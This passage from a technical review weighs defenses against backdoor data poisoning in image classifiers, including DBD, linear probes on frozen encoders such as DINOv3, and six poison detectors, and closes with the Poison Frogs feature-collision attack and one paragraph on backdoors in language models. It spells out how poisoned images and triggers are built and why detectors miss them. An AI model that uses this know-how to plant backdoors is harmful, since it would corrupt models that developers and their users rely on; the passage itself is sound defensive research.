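The attack success rate of 5.20 percent includes ordinary errors that the trigger did not cause. The head misclassifies 17.75 percent of clean test images, and some of those errors fall on the target class by chance. If they were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would receive about 2.0 percent of the clean test images.

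The target was class 3, "cat" in CIFAR-10, and classifiers confuse cats with dogs and other animals more than they confuse most classes. For ordinary misclassification to explain all of the 5.20 percent measured for BadNets, the classifier would have to mislabel images as cats 2.6 times as often as if its errors were spread evenly across classes, a high but possible rate. Misclassification probably accounts for at least two fifths of the measured success and perhaps nearly all of it.

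Blended is different because its 12.19 percent is six times the even share, and the symmetric loss cut it to 6.24 percent while accuracy changed by less than half a point. That loss is meant to weaken the influence of wrong labels, so the drop suggests the head had learned something about the Hello Kitty overlay from the poisoned examples. The same change of loss made almost no difference for BadNets.

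Triggers can also cause errors without any backdoor, since a dog is harder to recognize in a distorted or overlaid image. Showing the triggered images to a head trained on clean data would control for this, but the ablation does not do so. Another useful measure is robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the classifier still assigns to their true class. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, reports this measure. If robust accuracy stayed near 82 percent, the trigger would be doing little harm of any kind.

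### What the in-house encoder costs

When the developer has to train the encoder, freezing it saves very little. Huang and colleagues put the cost of SimCLR at roughly four times that of supervised training, the head stage at 60 percent and the last stage at twice. These are probably costs per epoch, since ten epochs of training a head could hardly take 60 percent as long as 200 epochs of training a whole network. On that reading, the full defense costs

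$$\frac{100\times 4 + 10\times 0.6 + 190\times 2}{200} \approx 3.9$$

times as much as ordinary training, and almost none of this comes from the head.

Later timings of DBD are less favorable. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, proposed a faster defense and ran DBD for comparison, with 1,000 epochs of SimCLR. On CIFAR-10, DBD's three stages took 30,000, 80 and 15,770 seconds, nearly 13 hours in all. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, they took 62 hours, including less than six minutes to train the head. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, found that DBD took 26,971 seconds, 27 times as long as the 997 seconds for ordinary training.

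The frozen stage also lost 12 to 14 points of accuracy, and the cause must lie mostly in the encoder's features. Wrong labels explain little of the loss, because it was just as large under the label-consistent attack, which has none. The network was large enough, since the same ResNet-18 regained about ten points once the last stage unfroze it.

Short pretraining is a plausible cause of the lost accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs to make their feature plots but for only 100 in the defense, because they wanted a purified encoder rather than a well-trained one. Self-supervised encoders usually keep improving well past 100 epochs, so a developer who planned to stop after the frozen stage would probably lose less accuracy by training longer.

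It is hard to say how much less, because Gao and colleagues report accuracy for their 1,000-epoch version only after the last stage. On the three dirty-label attacks that Huang and colleagues also tested, it was 91.4 to 92.3 percent, against 91.2 to 92.4 percent with 100 epochs. The longer pretraining made no visible difference to the finished classifier, presumably because fine-tuning retrains the features, which stay fixed in the frozen stage.

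The loss in accuracy can be larger on harder tasks. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, small heads on self-supervised encoders reached 48 to 53 percent on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Wu and colleagues got 71 percent from ordinary supervised training of a similar network, though the training settings differ. In Gao and colleagues' runs on a German traffic-sign dataset, even the full DBD averaged only 90.8 percent, against 97.4 without a defense. One likely reason is that SimCLR trains the encoder to ignore color changes and mirroring, while color and direction both matter on traffic signs.

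### Later runs that disagree

Gao and colleagues also object to the frozen stage because, they argue, training the head on the whole poisoned dataset can itself implant the backdoor. Their main example is the input-aware attack, in which a neural network generates a different trigger for each image. This attack had a 100 percent success rate against the full DBD on both CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs.

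The objection is plausible. Wu and colleagues note that input-aware triggers are often highly visible, so they may well shift the features enough for a linear head to learn the triggers. But Gao and colleagues' evidence is indirect. They measured how many poisoned examples got into the half of the data that DBD treats as trustworthy. The maximum over the whole procedure was 9.2 percent, compared with 1.1 percent for their own defense. This does not show whether the poisoned examples got in because of the linear head or the later fine-tuning.

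In another of their experiments, by contrast, the poisoned labels apparently taught the linear layer little. To adapt their defense to a developer without clean CIFAR-10 images, they briefly trained an encoder, froze it and trained a linear layer on the entire poisoned dataset for one epoch. Attack success was 8.9 to 10.2 percent across BadNets, Blended, WaNet and a clean-label attack. Accuracy was only about 52 percent, so evenly spread errors alone would put more than 5 percent of images in the target class, which was again "cat". The test was weak, however, because the linear layer was trained for only one epoch on a poor encoder.

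The runs by Xu and colleagues are stronger evidence against DBD as a whole. The table compares the three papers' attack success rates (%) against the full defense on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Huang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.96 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Blended | 1.73 | 0.7 | 100 |
| WaNet | 0.39 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Input-aware | not tested | 100 | 0.0 |
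| Label-consistent | 0.34 | 0.1 | 98.3 |
| SIG | not tested | not tested | 97.5 |
| CTRL | not tested | not tested | 57.8 |

SIG adds a faint wave pattern to images of the target class, and CTRL changes selected frequencies in them. Neither attack changes the labels. Xu and colleagues also found a 99.9 percent success rate for BPP, a dirty-label attack that reduces the number of colors in an image.

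DBD did much better against two attacks that change only the labels of training images. It cut their success rates from 99.2 to 1.6 percent and from 100 to 6.9 percent, while several other defenses failed against them. Label-free pretraining should work best against such attacks, because the encoder is never trained on anything the attacker has altered.

Both later papers use DBD as a baseline for their own defenses, so neither team had much reason to tune it. Even so, a faulty implementation is not the most likely explanation for Xu and colleagues' results. They used code from BackdoorBench wherever it was available, and BackdoorBench includes DBD. Baoyuan Wu, a lead author of the benchmark, also co-wrote the DBD paper. Using the benchmark's code, Wu and colleagues found that attack success against DBD mostly rose as the poisoned share increased from 0.1 to 10 percent, whereas Huang and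 colleagues had reported that the defense held at 20 percent.

### Settings that may explain the gap

Some differences between the experiments favor the attacker in the later runs. Huang and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class in the label-consistent attack. Xu and colleagues give a poison rate of 50 percent for clean-label attacks, presumably meaning half of the target class, which would double the number of poisoned images. They also used a slightly different network, PreActResNet18.

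For Blended, the strength of the overlay may matter most. The attack replaces an image $x$ with $(1-\lambda)x + \lambda t$, where $t$ is the overlaid picture. Huang and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.1$, while Wu and colleagues used 0.2 in their analyses of how networks learn this attack. If Xu and colleagues adopted 0.2, they changed each pixel twice as much as $\lambda = 0.1$ would.

Doubling the trigger could have a very large effect on a linear head. In the previous section's worked example, with 5 percent poison, doubling a shift raises attack success from 12 percent to about 97 percent. That example has two classes and idealized noise, so the numbers do not carry over directly, but the steep rise probably does. The 12.19 percent in the ablation may have been close to the point where attack success starts to rise steeply.

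Trigger strength cannot explain all the differences between results. On their ImageNet subset, Gao and colleagues used the same blend ratio, poisoned share and target label as Huang and colleagues, but measured 100 percent attack success for Blended, compared with 0.16 percent in the original paper. They pretrained ten times longer and may have drawn different classes. Longer pretraining might give an encoder more time to learn a pattern that covers the whole image and survives cropping. However, Blended failed in their CIFAR-10 run, which also used 1,000 epochs. The DBD results include no measure of variation between runs, so chance may also play a part.

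The target class also changed, from 3 ("cat") to 0 ("airplane"). DBD treats the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as clean, regardless of class. Cats are hard to classify, so relatively few images labeled "cat" are likely to enter that half, poisoned or not. Airplanes are easier to classify, so more of the poisoned images in a clean-label attack on that class may enter it. None of the three papers tests this explanation for DBD.

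### Which failures belong to the frozen stage

Xu and colleagues report results only for the final classifier, after the encoder has been unfrozen and retrained. A failure of that classifier does not necessarily mean that linear probing would have failed.

The clean-label failures are the easiest to explain by causes other than the frozen stage. DBD's filter is meant to catch examples whose labels do not fit their features. A triggered airplane labeled "airplane" does fit, so it can pass the filter. The last stage then trains the whole network on such images with their labels, and the network can learn the trigger as it would without any defense.

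When Huang and colleagues tested the label-consistent attack, they counted only 13 of the 1,250 poisoned images in the trusted half. They suggest that the distortions in these images make them resemble other classes to the network, which would raise their loss. SIG adds no such distortions, so the filter has less information for detecting its images. In the ablation, the label-consistent attack succeeded only 5.43 percent of the time against the frozen stage with DBD's symmetric loss, and 5.87 percent with the ordinary loss. The 98.3 percent success rate in the later run may well have arisen during fine-tuning.

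Failures on dirty-label attacks point more strongly to the frozen stage as the cause. A horse labeled "airplane" should have a high loss if the encoder still places it among horses. Many such images can enter the trusted half only if the head has already begun to fit the trigger or the encoder no longer places them with their true class. But only a few may enter at first. Once the model starts to learn the trigger during fine-tuning, other poisoned images get a lower loss, and more of them enter the trusted half at the next ranking.

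Gao and colleagues' own defense, which also selects examples repeatedly and trains with MixMatch, shows how abrupt this can be. It starts from 100 trusted images. The Blended attack succeeded 0.8 percent of the time when three of those images were poisoned and 99.9 percent of the time when four were. A final figure of 100 percent for DBD is therefore compatible with a frozen stage that failed only slightly or one that failed completely, and only a measurement after the second stage could distinguish the two.

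The CTRL attack is the clearest case against the frozen encoder, because *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* tested it without DBD's last stage. The attacker changes selected frequencies in 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 images, all from the target class. The change repeats across the whole image, so both views that SimCLR makes of an image are likely to contain it. With two-layer heads, attack success was 85.3 percent for SimCLR and, for two other self-supervised methods, 61.9 percent (BYOL) and 74.9 percent (SimSiam).

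The same experiments help to explain why BadNets is an easy test. Crops often cut off the corners of images, so a square patch in a fixed corner of the target-class images succeeded only 10.5 to 11.2 percent of the time, about the rate of random guessing with ten classes. Placing the patch at random positions, as in the attack by Saha and colleagues, raised the success rate to between 33 and 53 percent.

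Dirty-label attacks such as BadNets also give a label-free encoder less to learn from, because they put the trigger on images of many classes and only the false labels tie it to the target. CTRL puts the trigger on images of a single class, so deleting the labels does not remove the association. Clean accuracy does not reveal the attack, since the SimCLR encoder that CTRL compromised scored 80.5 percent, slightly more than the encoder on which the corner patch failed.

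## Experiments with clean third-party encoders

Downloading an encoder avoids the label-free pretraining that made DBD slow. Public encoders have usually trained on far more images than in-house ones, so their features are often better. But the head can still learn a backdoor, and in tests by Zhang and colleagues it often did.

### What training the head costs

A frozen encoder always produces the same feature vector for a training image, so the developer computes it once and stores it. Full fine-tuning changes the encoder after every batch, so the developer has to pass every image through it again in every epoch. The developer also has to compute gradients for the encoder's parameters, which takes about twice as long as the forward pass. Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bench CLS*, trained for 25 epochs with both methods on satellite images. Over that many epochs, full fine-tuning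 takes as much computation as about 75 forward passes per image, while a linear probe with stored features needs one.

Training a head on stored features also takes much less memory than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the largest DINOv3 encoder with the Adam optimizer takes about 107 gigabytes for the parameters, their gradients and two running averages, before counting any images. The stored feature vectors of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take up 0.8 gigabytes. Stored features also make it practical to train many heads and keep the best. In *CanViT*, such a search over training settings produced heads for five smaller DINOv3 encoders, and all five matched or beat the accuracy that Siméoni and colleagues had reported on a relabeled version of ImageNet.

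When features are stored, random crops and color changes, which often improve training, require a new vector for every altered copy. By a rough count of multiplications, one pass of CIFAR-10 through the largest DINOv3 encoder, with the images enlarged to 512 pixels a side, takes about 20 times as much computation as training a ResNet-18 from scratch for 200 epochs. With an 86-million-parameter DINOv3 encoder and images enlarged to 256 pixels a side, the pass takes about a fifteenth as much computation as that training. The developer also has to run the encoder for every prediction after training.

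### Accuracy on ordinary photographs

Linear probes on public encoders are very accurate on everyday images. Siméoni and colleagues compared probes on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where DINOv3 reached 88.4 percent accuracy and two large encoders trained on captions, Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's PEcore, reached 89.1 and 89.3 percent. On the plant and animal species of iNaturalist 2021, DINOv3 led with 89.8 percent, ahead of PEcore with 87.0 and SigLIP 2 with 82.7.

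The choice of encoder can matter more than these averages suggest. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) includes probes on medium-sized versions of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. The probes' accuracy differed by less than two points on ImageNet, scenes and food, but on aircraft models DINOv3 scored 82.0 percent and SigLIP 2 scored 62.8 percent.

These experiments compare probes with each other, so they do not show how much accuracy fine-tuning would add. On an easy task like CIFAR-10, a developer who downloads a strong encoder gives up almost no clean accuracy by freezing it. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on 15 public encoders and 18 datasets. A DINOv3 encoder with about 300 million parameters reached 98.8 percent on CIFAR-10, so fine-tuning could add at most 1.2 points.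 By comparison, the ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues trained end to end without a defense reached about 95 percent, and their frozen in-house encoder reached about 82 percent.

### When the task does not match the pretraining

Freezing the encoder reduces performance more when the task depends on details that the encoder's training did not emphasize. *DinoDental* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared frozen and fully fine-tuned DINOv3 encoders on dental images.

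| Task | Encoder | Frozen | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which wisdom teeth are present, X-rays (accuracy, %) | DINOv3-L | 78.0 | 91.7 |
| Nine kinds of findings, X-rays (mean average precision, %) | DINOv3-S | 79.0 | 95.1 |
| Locating abnormal teeth, X-rays (average precision, %) | DINOv3-L | 30.4 | 34.4 |
| Outlining tooth conditions, photographs (average precision, %) | DINOv3-L | 26.5 | 25.3 |

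The heads for the last two tasks have about 20 million trainable parameters, so training them is far from linear probing. Fine-tuning improved results on all three X-ray tasks in the table and slightly worsened them on the photographs, which look more like DINOv3's training images.

Although the frozen classifier scored 78 percent on the wisdom-tooth task, it correctly identified an average of only 44 percent of the images in each of the four classes, so it mostly recognized the common arrangements. Two of the classes differ only in which side of the jaw lacks a tooth. Self-supervised training often mirrors images at random, so an encoder may not learn to distinguish left from right. If DINOv3 was trained this way, part of the 14-point gap is specific to this task rather than to X-rays in general.

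In experiments by Odonnat and colleagues, the DINOv3 encoder that scored 98.8 percent on CIFAR-10 scored 67.1 percent on photographs from wildlife cameras, 61.0 percent on quick doodles and 5.1 percent on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells labeled by genetic treatment. The other three encoder families scored 2.1 to 5.1 percent on RxRx1. RxRx1 is hard for any method, so freezing the encoder does not explain the whole shortfall.

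Sometimes a mismatch between the encoder and the data removes information before the encoder can use it. Guthrie and colleagues' satellite images contain infrared bands, but DINOv3 accepts only red, green and blue. The mismatch can also be in content. Zhang and colleagues classified traffic signs using a small encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, which contains no signs, and reached 79 to 82 percent accuracy. Gao and colleagues reached 97.4 percent by training a whole network on the signs.

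Full fine-tuning can perform poorly when labels are scarce. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) studies how to detect manipulated regions in images. With 5,123 training images, full fine-tuning of the two smaller DINOv3 encoders was unstable and gave average F1 scores of 0.22 and 0.11 out of 1. The paper suggests that training so many parameters on so little data may overwrite what the encoder learned in pretraining.

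A common compromise is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights in place and trains small matrices that are added to them. Tang and colleagues found that LoRA often matched full fine-tuning on dental images. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, however, reports that full fine-tuning beat LoRA on chest X-rays by 2.1 to 5.1 points of AUROC for two DINOv3 encoders. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) recommends going beyond linear probing to methods such as LoRA for specialized medical images.

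That advice conflicts with using freezing as a defense, which relies on the labels having no effect on the features. LoRA trains its added matrices on the labels, so poisoned labels can again change the features, although restricting training to small matrices may limit the damage.

A developer can recover some accuracy without training the encoder by taking features from a different place inside it. Odonnat and colleagues raised DINOv3's accuracy on the wildlife photographs from 67.1 to 72.9 percent by using the output of an activation function in the last layer instead of the layer's final output. The same change lowered accuracy on aircraft by 1.8 points. On RxRx1, the best location in the encoder gave 10.0 percent, about twice the usual figure, though they chose that location using the test results. Earlier layers may also preserve more of a trigger, because fewer processing steps have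 removed small visual details by that point. A developer who changes the features should therefore measure the trigger shift again.

### The head learns the backdoor

Zhang and colleagues tested the case in which the encoder is clean and only the labeled data are poisoned. They pretrained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on STL-10, a collection of 100,000 unlabeled photographs, and froze it. They then trained a three-layer head on its features to classify CIFAR-10. The attacker had poisoned 20 percent of the images labeled "bird", the target class. For the dirty-label attacks, this was 1,250 images, or 2.5 percent of the training data.

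BadNets succeeded 92.21 percent of the time and Blended 89.12 percent. The clean-label attack SIG succeeded 89.10 percent of the time with 1,000 poisoned images. Clean accuracy was about 85 percent in each case. If the remaining errors were spread evenly across the other classes, the classifier would assign fewer than 2 percent of images to the target class by chance, so nearly all of the measured success must come from the trigger.

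The encoder had never been exposed to the attacker's images or labels. The label premise therefore held completely, and the attack still worked.

Zhang and colleagues tried seven attacks on other combinations of encoder and task. In the table, the traffic-sign results use the German dataset and the CIFAR-10 encoder. The ImageNet-10 results use a ten-class subset of ImageNet and an encoder pretrained on 100 ImageNet classes. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success, in percent.

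| Attack | Traffic signs | ImageNet-10 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 81.8 / 95.0 | 85.1 / 92.9 |
| TaCT | 82.0 / 89.2 | 85.9 / 95.0 |
| Blended | 81.3 / 90.4 | 85.0 / 40.4 |
| SIG | 81.9 / 74.4 | 86.3 / 55.3 |
| Adap-Blend | 80.9 / 69.7 | 86.4 / 24.1 |
| Adap-Patch | 78.5 / 28.2 | 85.7 / 6.5 |
| WaNet | 80.7 / 8.8 | 85.7 / 3.3 |

The weakest attacks, WaNet, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, all vary the trigger from one poisoned image to another. Zhang and colleagues attribute the attacks' limited success to this variation. The theory also predicts this effect, because shifts that vary from image to image partly cancel. All three attacks also add some triggered images with correct labels, which train the head to ignore the trigger.

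TaCT's trigger is meant to work on only one source class. The attacker relabels triggered images from that class and adds triggered images from a few other classes with their correct labels. A linear head with several classes can learn this backdoor, which is surprising because the trigger should matter only in combination with a particular class. The trigger raises the target's score relative to the true class $y$ by $(w_t - w_y)\cdot\Delta$, which depends on $y$. Training can therefore produce weights with which the trigger lowers the score of the source class and raises the scores of the others.

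These results are fairly stable. In three runs on the traffic signs, attack success ranged from 91 to 96 percent for BadNets and from 83 to 92 percent for Blended. The results also do not depend on the convolutional design of ResNet-18. With a vision transformer as the encoder, Zhang and colleagues measured attack success of 87.6 percent for BadNets, 82.5 percent for Blended and 63.0 percent for SIG.

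### Why DBD's frozen stage did so much better

In DBD's frozen stage, with ordinary loss, attack success was more than 75 points lower, although both experiments used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and SimCLR.

| | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder's training images | CIFAR-10, including the poisoned images | STL-10, clean |
| Head | One linear layer, trained for ten epochs | Three layers |
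| Poisoned images (dirty-label) | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Target class | Cat | Bird |
| Clean accuracy | About 82% | About 85% |
| BadNets | 5.20% | 92.21% |
| Blended | 12.19% | 89.12% |

Poison rate does not explain the gap in attack success, because Zhang and colleagues used half as many poisoned images as Huang and colleagues and still measured far higher success. Zhang and colleagues' 20 percent is a share of the target class, whereas Huang and colleagues' 5 percent is a share of the whole dataset.

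**Domain match.** A poor match between pretraining and task is also an unlikely cause. STL-10 and CIFAR-10 share nine of their ten classes, and the STL-10 encoder gave better clean accuracy than DBD's own encoder. BadNets succeeded 92 to 95 percent of the time on all three combinations of encoder and task, including traffic signs with an encoder pretrained without them and ImageNet-10 with an encoder trained on ImageNet. Blended succeeded much less often on ImageNet-10, but that test also had larger images and fewer poisoned ones, so the domain is only one possible reason.

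**Head depth.** Three layers with nonlinear steps between them can combine features in ways that a linear layer cannot, which might make a trigger easier to learn. It is unclear whether this head had such steps. Zhang and colleagues call it a multilayer perceptron, which normally has them, but their explanation of why detectors fail describes the features just before the last layer as merely a linear transformation of the encoder's output. If that description is exact, the three layers are equivalent to a single matrix, and the head can represent nothing that a linear probe cannot. Depth may have helped the head learn the trigger, but the theory shows that one linear layer is enough to learn it when the shift is large.

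**Length of head training.** Huang and colleagues stopped training the head after ten epochs. Gradient descent slowly adjusts weights along directions in which the features vary little, so a short run acts somewhat like a penalty on those weights. Gao and colleagues also measured low attack success, about 9 to 10 percent, for a linear layer trained for one epoch. But when Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss over the first epochs, the head fitted BadNets examples about as quickly as clean ones, and Blended examples more slowly. Short training therefore explains low attack success better for Blended than for BadNets.

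**Trigger size.** Huang and colleagues used a two-by-two-pixel square and a 10 percent overlay. Zhang and colleagues generated their triggers with a public software toolbox, whose patches and overlays may well be stronger. In the theory's worked example, a success rate of 5.2 percent with 5 percent poison corresponds to a shift of about 2.9 standard deviations, and a success rate of 92.2 percent with 2.5 percent poison corresponds to about 7.7. For Blended, the shifts are 3.2 and 7.5. In that idealized setting, a shift two to three times as large would close the whole gap in success rates. A three-by-three square already covers more than twice as many pixels as a two-by-two one.

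Huang and colleagues trained their encoder on the poisoned images, which may have protected it, since random crops can teach an encoder to ignore a small patch like the BadNets square. Zhang and colleagues' encoder was not trained on the trigger, so it had no chance to learn to ignore it. The Blended overlay covers the whole image and survives cropping, which would explain why it did better than BadNets against DBD. If this account is right, training an encoder on the poisoned images can make it safer against a dirty-label attack. The same training is harmful when the trigger appears on only one class, as the CTRL attack showed.

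The evidence rules out the poison rate as the main cause and makes domain mismatch unlikely. Most plausibly, the trigger moved the features further in Zhang and colleagues' experiment because it was stronger, the encoder had no exposure to it, or both. The WaNet results support this explanation, since WaNet was the only trigger that was weak in both experiments, with 9.5 percent success against DBD's frozen stage and 8.8 and 3.3 percent in the table above.

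An experiment that needs fairly little compute could separate the remaining causes. A researcher would train two SimCLR encoders on CIFAR-10, one with the triggered images and one without, and then train an identical linear layer on each with the same poisoned labels. Repeating this with two trigger strengths would show how much the trigger's strength and the encoder's exposure to triggered images each matter.

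For a developer, the practical difference between the two papers is smaller than the difference in their numbers. DBD's low figures come from an encoder trained on the suspect images, with small triggers and a briefly trained head. Zhang and colleagues tested the case of a developer who downloads an encoder, so DBD's figures are not a reliable guide to the results that developer will get.

### Larger encoders and text

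Zhang and colleagues' encoders are small by current standards. The DINOv3 studies above measured accuracy on clean labels, so they cannot show whether a linear probe on DINOv3 would learn a backdoor. To test this directly, researchers could poison a labeled dataset, train a single linear layer on DINOv3 or CLIP features, and measure attack success for several triggers.

Theory does not clearly favor either outcome. A better encoder may respond less to irrelevant changes, which makes the shift smaller. But it may also place images of the same class closer together, which makes any given shift larger relative to the natural spread, and its longer feature vectors let a head add up more small shifts.

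Odonnat and colleagues provide indirect evidence about whole-image triggers. They trained a head on DINOv3 features of clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on corrupted ones. Accuracy fell from 98.8 percent to 95.6 with altered contrast, 88.4 with speckle noise and 87.5 with motion blur. Changes that cover the whole image can therefore shift DINOv3's features enough to alter the predictions of an unpoisoned head. A poisoned head could also exploit smaller shifts in directions that do not affect ordinary predictions, which accuracy on corrupted images does not measure. These corruptions are stronger than a faint overlay, so the result shows only that strong whole-image triggers are worth testing.

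Results on small images also may not carry over. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that over 73 percent of the defenses had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only about 20 percent of the papers used the full ImageNet. Most evaluations used simple, visible patches as triggers. When Abad and colleagues retested representative defenses on harder datasets and with less obvious triggers, many performed much worse than published. This is a reason to be cautious about DBD's favorable numbers in particular.

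Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) tested partial freezing on language models in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*. They first compared the representations of neighboring layers to find the layers where the representation changes most abruptly. In most of their models, fine-tuning altered these layers most, whatever the training data. Freezing them while fine-tuning the rest reduced the success of backdoor attacks by up to 40 percent.

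This fits the idea that freezing blocks one way for poisoned labels to affect the model. Freezing only some layers is a much weaker intervention than training only a head, because the remaining layers can still learn the trigger. Text may also be a harder case for a frozen encoder. A typical text trigger is a rare word or phrase, and a general-purpose language model has to represent the words it reads, so the trigger is presumably often easy to detect in the features.

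### Why poisoned examples are harder to find

If the head can learn the trigger, the developer might try to remove the poisoned images before training the head. Zhang and colleagues tested six detectors in their CIFAR-10 setup and found that none removed enough of the poisoned images.

The detectors look for different signs of poisoning:

- Activation clustering divides the feature vectors of each class into two groups and treats the smaller group as suspect.
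- Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the vectors of a class vary most and removes the images that lie furthest out along it. SPECTRE does the same after rescaling the vectors with an estimate of their normal variation.
- STRIP overlays other pictures on an image and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it would if a trigger controlled it.
- Confusion training trains the model on the suspect data and, at the same time, on clean images with random wrong labels. The wrong labels should destroy what the model knows about ordinary features, so that only poisoned images are still easy to fit.
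- ASSET also trains in opposite directions on clean and suspect data, and looks for images whose loss behaves differently.

Zhang and colleagues gave 1,000 clean images to confusion training and ASSET. They then deleted whatever each detector flagged and trained a new head on the rest. The table shows the percentage of poisoned images caught, the percentage of clean images wrongly flagged and the attack success afterward. Without any detector, attack success was 92.2 percent for BadNets and 89.1 percent for Blended.

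| Detector | BadNets: caught | Wrongly flagged | Attack success | Blended: caught | Wrongly flagged | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 6.1 | 6.2 | 87.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 83.0 |
| Activation clustering | 71.9 | 5.6 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 82.5 |
| Spectral signatures | 49.8 | 37.2 | 59.2 | 64.5 | 36.8 | 39.2 |
| SPECTRE | 22.2 | 37.9 | 74.8 | 29.4 | 37.7 | 68.6 |
| Confusion training | 0.0 | none | 92.2 | 0.0 | none | 89.1 |
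| ASSET | 32.2 | 1.2 | 64.7 | 22.9 | 1.5 | 87.1 |

STRIP and SPECTRE did no better than chance. STRIP flagged poisoned and clean images at about the same rate. The totals for SPECTRE and spectral signatures imply that each removed about 18,750 images, or 1,875 per class if the removals were even. The target class had 6,250 images, so picking 1,875 at random would have caught 30 percent of the poison, while SPECTRE caught 22 and 29 percent. Spectral signatures did somewhat better, but only by discarding more than a third of the clean data, and clean accuracy fell from 85 to 78 percent.

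Activation clustering caught almost three quarters of the BadNets images, the best result in the table, but the attack still succeeded 76 percent of the time. The remaining poisoned images, about 350, made up less than 1 percent of the data, so a detector has to catch nearly all of the poison to be useful here.

These failures occur mainly because training only the head does not change the encoder's features. Zhang and colleagues plotted the features and saw a clear boundary between poisoned and clean images after full fine-tuning, but a blurred boundary or none after training only the head. Detectors based on clustering therefore have little separation to detect.

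A linear head can still learn the trigger, because it can use a single direction that hardly affects overall distances. Suppose an encoder outputs 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger raises one of them by 8. Two clean images of the same class are typically 32 units apart, while a clean and a triggered image are 33 units apart. That 3 percent difference would have little effect on clustering, but a linear head can put its weight on the one feature that changed by eight standard deviations. In the worked example from the theory, with 2.5 percent poison, that is enough for about 95 percent attack success.

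Confusion training fails for a related reason. It works by making the model forget ordinary features, but a frozen encoder keeps them because only the head is trained. Zhang and colleagues found that many clean images still had a low loss after the procedure, so a low loss no longer indicated poison.

Defenses that rely on the speed of learning also fail with a frozen encoder. Anti-backdoor learning assumes that a network fits poisoned examples first, so it isolates the examples whose loss falls fastest and trains the model to unlearn them. That assumption often holds when a whole network learns from scratch. Using a frozen encoder on the traffic signs, Zhang and colleagues isolated 1,960 images this way, and none was poisoned under either the BadNets or the Blended attack. A random selection would have included about 28 poisoned images. The model was therefore unlearning clean images, and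 its accuracy fell from about 78 percent to below 40. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a defender should look for reliably clean examples instead of trying to recognize poisoned ones, and built their own defense on that idea.

A developer with enough computing power could also fine-tune a spare copy of the encoder on the suspect data, use its features to find the poisoned images, and then discard it. This would lose most of the computation saved by freezing the encoder. It would also be unreliable against attacks such as Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, which were designed to keep poisoned and clean features mixed even when the whole network is trained.

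## Attacks built for a known frozen encoder

The poisons in the experiments above did not depend on the encoder; BadNets, for example, adds the same square whatever network the developer uses. An attacker who knows the encoder can design more effective poisons. Popular encoders are free to download, so the attacker can run any image through the developer's exact network and compute how to change each pixel to move the feature vector in a chosen direction. Because the encoder is frozen, the vectors stay the same while the developer trains the classifier. Fine-tuning the encoder would shift them, and the attacker would have to guess where they ended up.

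The attacker can also move an image's feature vector a long way with pixel changes too faint for a person to notice, a well-known weakness of neural networks. An image can therefore look like a dog to the person who labels it while its vector lies among those of fish.

### One poison beside one target

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built an attack on this weakness, called feature collision. It uses no trigger. The attacker picks one target image that the finished classifier should get wrong, such as a particular photograph of a fish that should come out as "dog". The attacker then takes a photograph of a dog, the base image, and alters it slightly so that its feature vector almost coincides with the fish's. With target image $x_t$, base image $x_b$ and encoder $g$, the poison is the solution of

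$$\min_x\ \|g(x)-g(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2 .$$

The first term pulls the features toward the target, and the second keeps the pixels close to the base image. The algorithm starts from the base image and alternates between a gradient step that shrinks the feature distance and an averaging step that moves the pixels partway back. The attacker does not alter the fish photograph, and the resulting image still looks like a dog, so labelers correctly label it "dog".

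A short calculation shows why one such image can be enough. Code "dog" as $+1$ and "fish" as $-1$, and suppose there are fewer training images than features, so that a linear head can fit every label exactly. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, finds the exact fit with the smallest weights. Call it $w_0$ for the clean data, with the constant folded in. Let $z_p$ be the poison's feature vector and $r$ the part of it that is orthogonal to every clean training vector. The clean head takes the poison for a fish and gives it a score of about $-1$. To fit the label $+1$, training has to change the weights to

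$$w = w_0 + \frac{2r}{\|r\|^2}.$$

The scores of the clean training images stay the same, because $r$ is orthogonal to all of them. The target's vector is $z_p + e$, where $e$ is the small remaining gap, so its score rises by

$$2 + \frac{2\,r\cdot e}{\|r\|^2}.$$

If the target also started at $-1$, it flips to "dog" whenever the gap $\|e\|$ is less than half of $\|r\|$. The target is not in the training set, so it has no training label to counteract this change.

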